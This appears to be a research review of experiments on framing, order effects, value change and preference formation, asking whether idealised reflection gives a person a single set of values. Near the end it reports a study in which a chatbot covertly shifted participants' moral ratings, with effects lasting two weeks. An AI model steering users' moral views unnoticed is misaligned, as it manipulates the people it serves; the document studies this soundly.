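Consistency also depends on noticing that the two problems are the same. When Levin and colleagues (2002) presented the two descriptions a week apart, people with a high need for cognition were no more consistent than others. An extrapolation method could presumably detect the match more reliably than a student does, but it would still need a way to choose between the two answers.

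In principle, showing people both descriptions at once stops their answers from depending on which they see first. The political scientist James Druckman found in 2004 that framing effects shrank or disappeared when people also saw the rival description, or discussed the problem with others who had. This is some of the best evidence that exposure to more points of view can bring people with different starting points together.

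It is harder to predict what they would settle on. Gaines gave a third group a version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, and they chose the safe option slightly more often than either of the other two groups, rather than falling between them. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that people who know both descriptions often can't combine them and feel pulled back and forth, as a drawing of a cube can seem to flip between two positions. Kahneman recalled that when Tversky showed a group of public-health officials that their answers depended on the wording, they responded with "embarrassed silence". They could see that something was wrong but didn't know which answer to give up.

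### Philosophers and the order of cases

In the disease problem, people can at least check how many live and die. Moral dilemmas are harder because people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about what to do. Professional philosophers have spent years arguing about such cases, so they should be the least likely to be swayed by how a case is presented.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave philosophers and others pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected both groups about equally. Their 2015 study, which gave philosophers ample opportunity to avoid this effect, included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

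Everyone judged the familiar case in which a bystander flips a switch, diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. They also judged one of two other cases. In Push, the agent shoves a man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path, and in Drop, the agent pulls a lever that drops him there. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The table shows how many gave both cases the same rating:

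| Order | Push and Switch rated the same | Drop and Switch rated the same |
|---|---|---|
| Switch first | 24% | 46% |
| Switch second | 45% | 70% |

These figures combine the philosophers with the other participants because Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found no reliable difference in how strongly order affected the two groups. Most of the change came from Switch, whose average rating went from mildly good (3.2) when it came first to mildly bad (4.2) when it followed one of the other cases. The rating of Push changed by only 0.3.

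This lopsidedness fits the argument of *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) that order affects judgements only of actions that people normally accept, and only when a case they find unacceptable comes just before. That claim is a little too strong, since the small change for Push was statistically reliable, but the pattern suggests that some judgements are much firmer than others. Fred will probably condemn pushing the man whichever case he considers first. He will probably accept the switch if he considers it first, but may become doubtful about it if he considers the footbridge first.

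Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect on arguments on both sides, variants of the case and "different ways of describing the case", and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took the request seriously enough to double the median time spent on the first case, from 49 seconds to 98. The order effect didn't shrink, although the study was large enough to detect a fairly modest reduction.

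Framing effects were just as persistent. In disaster problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the first problem they saw described outcomes as deaths, compared with 32% when it described them as lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who said they had expertise on framing or already held stable opinions about it seemed no less susceptible, though the comparisons between smaller groups of philosophers are less certain.

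A minute and a half is a short time to settle a moral question, so these results are weak evidence of what a month of argument would do. They are better evidence that past reflection doesn't protect people from order effects. Many of these philosophers had been thinking about trolley problems for years, and the order of the cases still affected their answers.

### From cases to principles

Order would matter even more if it affected the principles people adopt, since they might apply those principles to many other cases. In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found evidence that it does. They asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. Among the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% supported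 the doctrine, compared with only 46% of those who had seen Push first.

The 2015 study did not replicate that finding. In it, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing it second. The new study differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few to rule out the earlier effect. Still, the evidence that the order of cases can change a philosopher's principles is now much weaker.

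Which cases the philosophers saw had a smaller effect. After the lever version, 32% said that harming one person to help several is morally better when done in a personal, face-to-face way, compared with 22% after the push version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted a difference in this direction, but they describe their findings about principles as mixed.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, have since tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Their version of the disease problem produced the largest effect and clearly influenced the philosophers. In another problem, a man could divert a shark, saving five swimmers but killing a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more readily that he should do so when the question mentioned the swimmers' rescue than when it mentioned the fisherman's death, while philosophers showed no reliable effect.

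Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage for philosophers. It may be one, but the difference between the groups across all five problems was not statistically significant. They also acknowledge that the result for laypeople in the shark problem would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. Earlier researchers had reported that philosophers judge their own actions differently from other people's, but Horvath and Wiegmann found that this bias probably doesn't exist. The effect in the disease problem has therefore held up better among philosophers than several of the others.

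### Judging cases side by side

If the trouble comes from taking cases one after another, people could consider them together, but this often changes their preferences. Suppose one job pays you and everyone with similar credentials $75,000, and another pays you $85,000 but the others $95,000. People who see one offer at a time tend to rate the job with equal pay higher, whereas people who see both tend to choose the one that pays them more.

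The usual explanation is that some features are hard to judge on their own. Fred may not know whether $85,000 is a lot, but he can easily see that it is more than $75,000. That is a good reason to trust the comparison. But Fred would only have one of the jobs, and he might spend years resenting his better-paid colleagues without ever thinking about the $75,000 he turned down. Seeing the offers together helps him compare the salaries, but it may also make it harder for him to judge what each job would be like.

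Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, applied joint presentation to the trolley problem. Separately, most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of dropping a man in front of it. There are at least three principles that someone could use to deal with the two cases:

- The *utilitarian* principle looks only at the outcome, and supports acting in both cases.
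- The *action* principle forbids actively causing harm, and supports acting in neither.
- The *intention* principle, another name for the doctrine of double effect, forbids only intended harm. It supports diverting the trolley but not dropping the man.

Only the intention principle fits most people's judgements when they consider the cases separately, but when participants considered the cases together, they tended to reject it. Some adopted the utilitarian principle and others the action principle, so they became more consistent but in opposite directions. Barak-Corren and colleagues warn that presenting cases together may polarise moral judgement.

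This was a disagreement between people, so it doesn't prove that one person would reach different answers on two occasions. Those who chose the utilitarian principle may have leaned that way all along. But it does show that comparing cases directly can remove a conflict without favouring either resolution, as with Fred's job preferences. When Barak-Corren and colleagues instead made people choose between two harmful actions, people preferred the one that saved more lives, even though it was more aversive. Joint presentation thus gives a clearer answer when people can't refuse to act.

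Different kinds of careful thought also seem to push people in different directions. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, 39% of people told to reflect gave the two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of those given no such instruction. In the other study, presenting the cases together made people more likely to treat them alike. The comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions, but it would be reasonable to ask an idealised Fred both to reflect on each case and to compare them.

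A third kind of reflection is thinking about one's reasons. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports an experiment in which this made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. This fits poorly with the common theory that utilitarian judgements come from controlled thinking and judgements about forbidden actions come mostly from emotion. If that theory were simply correct, more reflection of any kind should make people more utilitarian.

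### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

An experiment on shopping best illustrates how someone can become consistent without first having a definite preference. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is effectively random. They then named the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something at that price.

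The number had a large influence. These are the average prices for the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest:

| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and his co-authors call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose Fred would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If someone asks whether he would buy the ordinary bottle for $25, he could say yes or no. Once he says yes, he has to value the rare bottle at more than $25 to be consistent.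 If the question had been about $8 and he had said no, he could have ended up with a much lower pair of prices that was equally consistent.

Uncertainty about quality might explain the effect for wine, so Ariely and colleagues also tested an unpleasant noise. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people, mostly students, and asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Then everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for various lengths of the noise. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups knew what the noise was like, and hearing more of it did not remove the difference.

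Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report in a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. More information about the experience would not obviously help them.

The size of these effects is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the experiment with ordinary goods and found very weak effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect than the original. A random number may therefore not be able to triple what most people will pay for a keyboard.

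The argument about consistency requires only a small effect, however. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered all their earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if their first choice had been arbitrary. They would make each later choice fit the earlier ones. A method for repairing inconsistent preferences would leave this person's preferences unchanged, so the result would still depend on the arbitrary first choice.

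The students' rankings support a single answer better than their prices do. Nearly all of them preferred the keyboard to the trackball, whatever their social security numbers, and presumably would have done so on another day. But students with high numbers would pay more for the trackball than students with low numbers would pay for the keyboard. Money spent on a keyboard can't be spent on other things, so the arbitrary part of their valuations affects how they trade one kind of good against another, as Fred must when he chooses between his parents and his career.

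## How values change with experience and group membership

Most of the experiments on framing and order lasted about an hour at most. Jobs, friendships and moves can influence what a person wants over many years, so their effects could be much larger. These effects are also harder to interpret, because what a person wants can change without any change in their values.

Suppose Fred moves abroad, and two years later he cares much more about a steady income than he used to. There are at least three possible explanations:

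- He *learned a fact*. Firms in his new country lay people off more often than he had assumed.
- He *adapted to his circumstances*. He spent his savings on the move and can't afford a month without pay. If he became rich, he would stop worrying.
- He *came to value something different*. Even with his old beliefs and his old bank balance, he would now choose security over adventure.

If Fred's preferences change because he learns a fact, reflection can still give a single answer, since a fully informed Fred would know that fact on every path. It can also do so if he adapts to new circumstances, because he may have had one consistent preference all along, for security when he is poor and adventure when he is rich. If his values change, reflection could lead to different answers, but only if a different life would have changed his values differently.

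Researchers can sometimes separate these explanations, though questionnaires rarely do. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan et al., 2014) mentions an earlier study in which migrants came to value security more. People in the host country didn't value security especially highly, so the migrants' values more likely changed because migration had made them feel less secure than because they were picking up local values.

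### Values over the years

Most of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). People rate how important each value is to them, then do so again years later.

One common measure is rank-order stability, the correlation between people's positions at two times. If people are ranked by how much they care about power, for example, the correlation is 1 when their order stays the same and 0 when the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

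*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and found their priorities "highly stable". The exception was women's concern for security, conformity and tradition, which became less stable after the age of 50. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The average correlation was 0.69 between the first and second surveys and 0.77 between the second and third.

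*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) reports lower figures for a Dutch panel of 1,599 people aged 16 to 84, using data from 2008 to 2020. The average correlation between their answers in 2008 and in 2020 was 0.44, but after only one year it was already 0.53. People can hardly have changed their values so much in one year and then so little over the next eleven, so much of the early drop probably comes from noise in their answers. If all of it does, the correlation between their underlying values in 2008 and in 2020 would be about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83.

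Values changed most among the young and, on average, hardly changed in the oldest generation. Leijen and colleagues' fitted model implies that the importance of stimulation to the youngest generation fell by between half and two thirds of a point in twelve years. That is a large change, about three quarters of a standard deviation among people of similar background. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) likewise found, using two long-running German panels, that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before adulthood.

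Individuals vary a lot around these averages. Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ordered nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47, and at least one person's ordering had almost completely reversed. Even 0.70 overstates people's stability, because most people put benevolence near the top, so two strangers' orderings would also be somewhat alike.

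Researchers disagree about whether life events cause people's values to change. According to *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009), people who went through more life-changing events also changed their values more, and age mattered little once events were taken into account. In *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) found no connection between events and value change, although their respondents had been through a wide range of good and bad events. The second result gives some support to the view that idealised reflection leads to a single answer, but it applies to people in midlife, whose values may already have settled.

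A panel study can show how stable Fred's values were in the life he led, but not what they would have been in a different life. If they barely changed over the twelve years, that may be because almost nothing would have changed them, or because little happened to him. Few people in these panels will have had an experience as transformative as becoming a vampire, the example L. A. Paul uses.

### Choosing a path and being changed by it

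Police officers value obedience to rules more than most people do. The job may have changed their values (socialisation), or people who already had those values may have chosen the job (self-selection). A survey of serving officers can't separate these two effects, so Bardi and colleagues measured people's values near the beginning of three kinds of life transition, and again later.

| New life | People followed | Did their values fit at the start? | Did their values move further towards it? |
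|---|---|---|---|
| Police training in England | 39 recruits, for nine months | Yes | No |
| A degree in psychology or business | 196 students, for two years | Yes | Not overall |
| Migration from Poland to Britain | 151 migrants, for 18 months | Mostly | Yes, overall |

In their second week of training, the police recruits already valued power and conformity more, and self-direction less, than other Britons their age. The difference was fairly small, accounting for about 7% of the variation in those three values. Nine months later, after they had helped with real police work, none of the three had reliably changed. With only 39 recruits, though, the study could easily have missed a small change.

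Psychology students began their degrees valuing benevolence and universalism more than business students did, and power less. This difference accounted for about 20% of the variation. To test whether a few weeks at university had caused it, Bardi and colleagues also surveyed 107 people who planned to study one of the two subjects but would not start for another 8 to 11 months. The two groups already differed in the same ways.

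Some students' values did change in a way that fitted their plans. Psychology students who were considering a career in management came to value power more between the start of their first year and the start of their third. Bardi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the prospect of being a manager had changed the students' values or the change in values had led them to consider management.

The Polish migrants show the clearest signs of socialisation. On arrival, they already differed from people of their age in Poland on six of the eight values that separate the two countries, each time in the British direction. Their values then became more like those of people in Britain. The difference between the migrants and the British accounted for 31% of the variation in values on arrival, 26% after nine months and 16% after eighteen. (The paper labels these figures as d, a different measure of effect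 size, but its test statistics show that they are shares of variation.)

Only two of the migrants' values changed reliably when considered separately, and socialisation doesn't explain one of those changes well. The migrants arrived valuing self-direction about as much as people in Britain did, and came to value it more. Bardi and colleagues suggest that the migrants may have overcompensated in trying to fit in, or that a freer life had given them more chances to act on this value. The study also has no comparable group of Poles who stayed at home for those eighteen months, and it leaves out migrants who went back. If people who disliked British ways were more likely to leave, the study may overstate how adaptable migrants in general are.

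Bardi and colleagues conclude that people's values change more when more of their life changes at once. A police officer who loves independence can still be independent at weekends, whereas a migrant has a new job, language, home and set of friends. That seems plausible, but three studies of very different people are weak evidence for it.

Self-selection makes Fred's path less arbitrary. If he joins the police because he already cares about order, his later concern for order owes less to luck than it seems. But self-selection can also magnify small differences. Suppose Fred leans only slightly towards psychology at eighteen, and a bad interview sends him into business instead. We can't tell from a study of average students whether he would have had the same values at forty on either path. The answers of people almost equally drawn to two lives are the most likely to depend on which one they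 enter.

### Predicting one's own change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people can't foresee how they will change. If they could, an extrapolation method could simply ask them. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, asking some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds.

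Quoidbach and colleagues found that, at every age, people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. This was true of personality, basic values, and preferences such as favourite food and hobby. People also seemed willing to overpay for a future chance to enjoy what they liked now, such as a concert by their favourite band in ten years. The researchers conclude that people treat the present as the moment when they have finally become who they will be for the rest of their lives.

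The psychology writer Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories. People may have exaggerated how much they had changed, in which case their predictions could be right. The researchers had partly anticipated this by using a separate sample of people who had taken a personality test twice, about nine years apart. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.51 for people's recollections and 0.65 for their predictions. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but predict too little future change.

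This check is weaker than it looks. People who take a test twice give slightly different answers even if they haven't changed, which lowers the correlation. Someone who describes their present and past selves in one sitting can make the two descriptions consistent. Real change may therefore have been smaller than 0.52 suggests, and smaller than people remembered. The check also covers only personality, and Quoidbach and colleagues had no measurements of actual change in values.

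*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 young adults for a year and 203 for the four months around their graduation. Participants rated their personality and values at the start and end, predicted their later ratings, and tried to recall their earlier ones. The second group also took a short knowledge test.

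On average, people changed more than they had predicted (a difference of 0.72 standard deviations) and more than they later remembered (0.51). The errors in prediction came mainly from people who had declined. In the first group, people whose personality ratings fell had expected a rise of nearly 4 points out of 100, but their ratings dropped by about 12. Those whose ratings rose had expected a rise of nearly 8 points, and the actual rise was 13.

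Noise in the answers must have inflated these figures too, since it makes people seem to have changed when they haven't. The tendency to overlook change for the worse still matters for extrapolation, because a person who imagines a wiser future self may leave out how the same years could make them lazier or less kind.

A dispute about life satisfaction shows that an average can stay stable while individuals change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) compares people to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly changes though each lift is constantly moving. The paper reports that in a large American survey, people's satisfaction changed more over ten years than they had predicted, even though the national average was stable.

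Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, reply that the direction of change matters as well as its size. In the same survey, people predicted an average change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and actually changed by 0.97. But only 36% predicted too little change, while 38% were about right and 26% predicted too much. Both sides' calculations can be correct. People underestimated change on average, but it would be wrong to assume that any particular person does.

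Culture seems to affect the illusion as well. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they remembered, whereas Chinese participants expected about as much. The illusion may therefore be less universal than it seemed from the first study, but it still gives us some reason to distrust anyone who is sure their present values are final.

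### Preferences that follow choices

People's choices reflect their preferences but may also change them. In the standard experiment, which dates from 1956, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out a flaw in this design: ratings are imprecise. Izuma and Murayama (2013) found in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that researchers were still overlooking this flaw. If Fred gives two holidays the same score but slightly prefers Greece, he will probably choose Greece, and his next ratings may show the preference that his first ones didn't. His ratings would then have changed even though his preference hadn't.

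Later experiments removed this flaw, for example by having people choose between hidden options. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with no sign that unpublished null results explained it.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early experiment on jobs in which the effect had disappeared after 90 minutes. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations three years after choosing them. This happened only if they had made the choice themselves, not if a computer had told them what to choose.

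Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used real money to test whether choosing or rejecting an option changes people's preference for it, and found no effect. Participants first chose between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or worse, which let the experimenters decide at random whether participants would take or reject the target. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They took the target almost equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it.

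This is good evidence that choosing something doesn't automatically make people like it. As Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge, it is weaker evidence about difficult choices. People who take the obviously better of two lotteries don't need to justify the choice to themselves and don't learn anything about their own tastes, whereas someone who has given up a career to look after their parents has a strong reason to dwell on what was good about that decision.

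A choice would have more influence on Fred's final preferences if it also changed his preferences about other things. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, propose that choices do this. In their model, a person has an ideal point for each feature of the options, such as the taste of a beer and the colour of its label. After each choice, the ideal points move towards the chosen option, and the person pays more attention to the features that distinguished it from the rejected one. They simulated someone who began with no preference between two types of option. After some early choices that happened to favour one type, the simulated person developed a strong and lasting preference for it.

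Hornsby and Love then asked 953 Americans to vote for one of two fictional politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether they liked cats or dogs. After the vote, the politicians revealed opposite positions on abortion, immigration or trade, which the computer had assigned at random. Participants marked their own view on a scale from 1 to 100, where higher numbers were more right-wing.

| Participants | Median view if their candidate turned out left-wing | Median view if their candidate turned out right-wing |
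|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 39 | 56 |
| Republicans | 49.5 | 82 |
| Democrats | 31.5 | 40 |

The effect was smaller than it looks from the medians. If you picked one person from each group at random, the person from the group with the right-wing candidate would have the more right-wing view 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference among Democrats was not statistically significant.

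Participants were also asked how much they agreed with "your candidate" right after the vote, with the candidate's face on the screen. Some may have been showing loyalty without changing their minds about abortion, and nobody asked them again the next day.

People can also mistake answers they didn't give for their own. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues report an experiment run during a Swedish election campaign. They secretly altered voters' answers to a political survey to fit the opposing side, then asked the voters to explain the altered answers. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and some changed how they intended to vote. But when Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues used the same method in Argentina, for *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), voting intentions didn't change.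 People were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so they seem to have retained some sense of what they really thought.

### Roommates, discussion groups and parties

People usually choose their friends, so friends who think alike may have thought alike before they met. Assigning university roommates at random avoids this problem, because students with conservative roommates are then similar, on average, to students with liberal ones. If the two groups' views later differ, at least some students would have had different views with a different roommate.

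The comparison can't show which students those are. An average shift of 5 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 5 points, or that one student in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Even an average of zero could hide individual effects, if roommates shifted half of the students one way and half the other way by the same amount.

Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues (2006), in *Empathy or Antipathy?*, studied white students at a large American university who were randomly assigned a black roommate in their first year. Later in their degrees, these students were more likely than other white students to support affirmative action, and said they were more comfortable with people from minorities. However, there were few such students, and some of the change could have come from learning facts. A student who hears about a roommate's experience of discrimination may support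 a new policy because they already valued fairness.

*College roommates have a modest but significant influence on each other's political ideology* is both the title and the result of a 2021 paper by Strother, Piston and colleagues. Roommates are a fairly strong test of chance influence, because few other people Fred hadn't chosen would live so close to him for a year. If a roommate has only a modest effect on the average student, most people's politics probably don't depend on one such accident. But a life contains many of these accidents, and their effects may or may not cancel out.

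Deliberative polls come closer to idealised reflection. The organisers invite a random sample of the public, give them balanced information, and have them discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, often over a weekend. They usually assign people to groups at random too, so researchers can test whether a person's group affects their final view.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 of these polls. They checked whether group members had become more alike, moved together towards an extreme, or moved towards the views of the more privileged members. None of these patterns was routine or strong. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of group matters little in well-run discussions, because members should regularly have become more alike if small groups strongly influenced them. However, all the groups had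 the same briefing materials and a moderator, unlike friends having an argument.

Discussion also changes people's opinions less when they have already thought a lot about the issue. In a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss the local airport first and the other half to discuss the sharing of tax revenue between towns first. Discussion had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had considered before, than on opinions about the airport, which had been in the news for years. Once people have heard the main arguments, another discussion may not change their opinions much.

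Discussion can also bring opposing groups closer together. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Democrats and Republicans moved substantially closer on policy, while a control group that didn't attend showed no comparable change. This convergence was between people, so it doesn't prove that one person would reach the same view in every group. But it is evidence that people's starting allegiances don't determine the views they reach through careful discussion.

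Party labels have a much stronger effect when people can't discuss the policy. In *Party over Policy*, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed liberal and conservative students either a generous welfare policy or a strict one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the policy, they followed their own party almost regardless of the policy's content, even if they had thought about it carefully. They denied that the label had influenced them, but expected it to influence other people.

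Cohen's last experiment suggests why. The label changed what people assumed the policy would do, as well as how moral it seemed. To the extent that people were using the label to guess at facts, their values hadn't changed, and full information would remove the effect. John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) supports this explanation. Even a modest description of a policy affected people's opinions at least as much as the party labels did.

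The moral part of the effect is harder to remove. A liberal who thinks strict welfare rules are cruel may, on learning that Democrats support them, begin to see them as a way to help people become self-reliant. Both descriptions may be accurate, and someone who knew every fact about the policy would still have to decide which mattered more.

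## Where the evidence does and does not carry over to idealised reflection

One can put the case against a single answer for Fred in four steps:

1. What people say they want depends on the question, the wording, the order of cases, their experience and the company they keep.
2. Every extrapolation method either starts from those expressed preferences or reruns the processes that formed them.
3. Adding information, time and consistency doesn't remove the dependence.
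4. So different methods, and different orders within one method, give different results for the same person.

The experiments on reversals, framing and value change are good evidence for step 1, although some of the effects shrank in replication. Step 2 is hard to deny. A method might examine Fred's brain instead of relying on what he says, as Yudkowsky's dynamic would, but Fred's experiences and the people around him have shaped his brain too.

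The conclusion also needs the unstated assumption that admissible methods differ in whatever the result depends on. For example, Fred's result might depend on the order in which his judgements are taken, yet still be unique if every admissible method had to take his strongest judgements first.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3, which has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, at least one of Fred's preferences would still depend on the path he took. On the strong reading, this would be true of the preferences that matter most to him, such as whether he puts his parents before his career. Complete uniqueness requires the same answer to every question under every admissible method and order, so a single lasting difference would refute it. The strong reading needs much more evidence than the weak one.

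### What the experiments would have to show

A large effect on people who have thought for a minute doesn't support step 3 by itself. We also need to know what happens to the effect as conditions improve.

*Preference reversals* would support step 3 if different kinds of practice left the same person with different rankings. People's bids drift towards market prices, which is evidence for step 3, but reversals also fade in markets, which is evidence against it.

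*Framing effects* would support step 3 if people still favoured the option suggested by the description they read first, even when they knew the two descriptions were equivalent. The students who answered consistently in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study come close to this, since many of them seem to have repeated their first answer, but they had to notice the equivalence themselves. When Druckman's participants also saw the rival description, the effect shrank or vanished. Framing effects that come only from wording are therefore some of the weakest evidence for step 3.

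Order effects on moral judgement carry over to idealised reflection only if they persist when people can revise their early judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found such effects even in philosophers, but only in quick ratings, and the philosophers might have answered differently after reconsidering both cases.

*Changes in values* would support step 3 if two different lives left Fred with different values, and the difference remained after each version of Fred learned all about the other's life. Studies of migrants and roommates address only the first condition. Nobody has shown migrants what they would have valued if they had stayed home and then asked them to reconsider their values.

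Simulations already include some of the ideal conditions, and in Freivogel's model one starting point could still lead to several full equilibria. This would directly support step 3 if the model matched how real people reflect, but nobody has tested whether it does.

Even an experiment that varies the amount of thought may say little about the long run. Suppose the wording of a question produces a gap of 40 percentage points between two groups who think for one minute. Here are two invented accounts of what more thinking does:

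- *Fading*: each doubling of thinking time removes a tenth of the gap.
- *Lasting*: half of the gap never goes away, and each doubling removes a fifth of the rest.

| Thinking time | Gap if the effect fades | Gap if half of it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 | 40 |
| 2 minutes | 36 | 36 |
| 32 minutes | 24 | 27 |
| 17 hours | 14 | 22 |
| 1,000 years | 2 | 20 |

Doubling people's thinking time, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman roughly did, could not distinguish these two accounts. Telling them apart would take thousands of participants after half an hour of thought, but only several hundred per group after 17 hours. Existing experiments therefore do not settle what happens in the long run, mainly because they stop so early.

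### Why the dependence might disappear

The experiments' short duration is a better reason than their low stakes to doubt that the results carry over to idealised reflection. Paying people for their answers didn't eliminate preference reversals, and framing effects mostly persisted when the subject was a real pandemic. But no study has had people think about the disease problem for a year.

Unlike participants, an idealised Fred would also know every way of describing his options and every past influence on him. If he learned that his price for a keyboard came from his social security number, he could throw it out. But he would then need another price, and knowing where the old one came from wouldn't give him one. Knowing about an influence helps most when there is an uninfluenced answer to go back to.

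Warning people about a bias seems to protect them from it less than one might hope. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had told them about the bias. But Fred would know exactly how much the assistant had influenced him, which is much more than he would learn from a warning.

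Teng and colleagues tested whether such influences last. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided discussing morality. The persuasive chatbot argued for a more lenient judgement when a participant had rated an act above 5, and for a stricter one when the rating was below 5.

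| Conversation | People | Rating before | Rating straight after | Rating two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot kept off morality | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, so they probably didn't notice the persuasion. Teng and colleagues contrast the two-week effect with earlier findings that conformity to other people usually wears off in about three days.

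There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this to Fred. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something twice, so drift could explain some of the change. The control ratings don't rule this out, because their average was already near the middle and would stay there even if the high ones fell and the low ones rose. However, the researchers report further analyses that do rule it out. People's views on how severely to punish the same acts changed much less consistently, which makes it less clear that their values had changed. No act received both treatments, so the experiment doesn't show that one person could end up with either of two opposite views about the same act.

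Some inconsistent answers may also come from noise or indifference. Noise doesn't explain why a whole group leans one way, but indifference can, because even a slight influence can decide between options that a person likes equally. Indifference also wouldn't prevent a single answer, since an idealised Fred could rank the two options as a tie.

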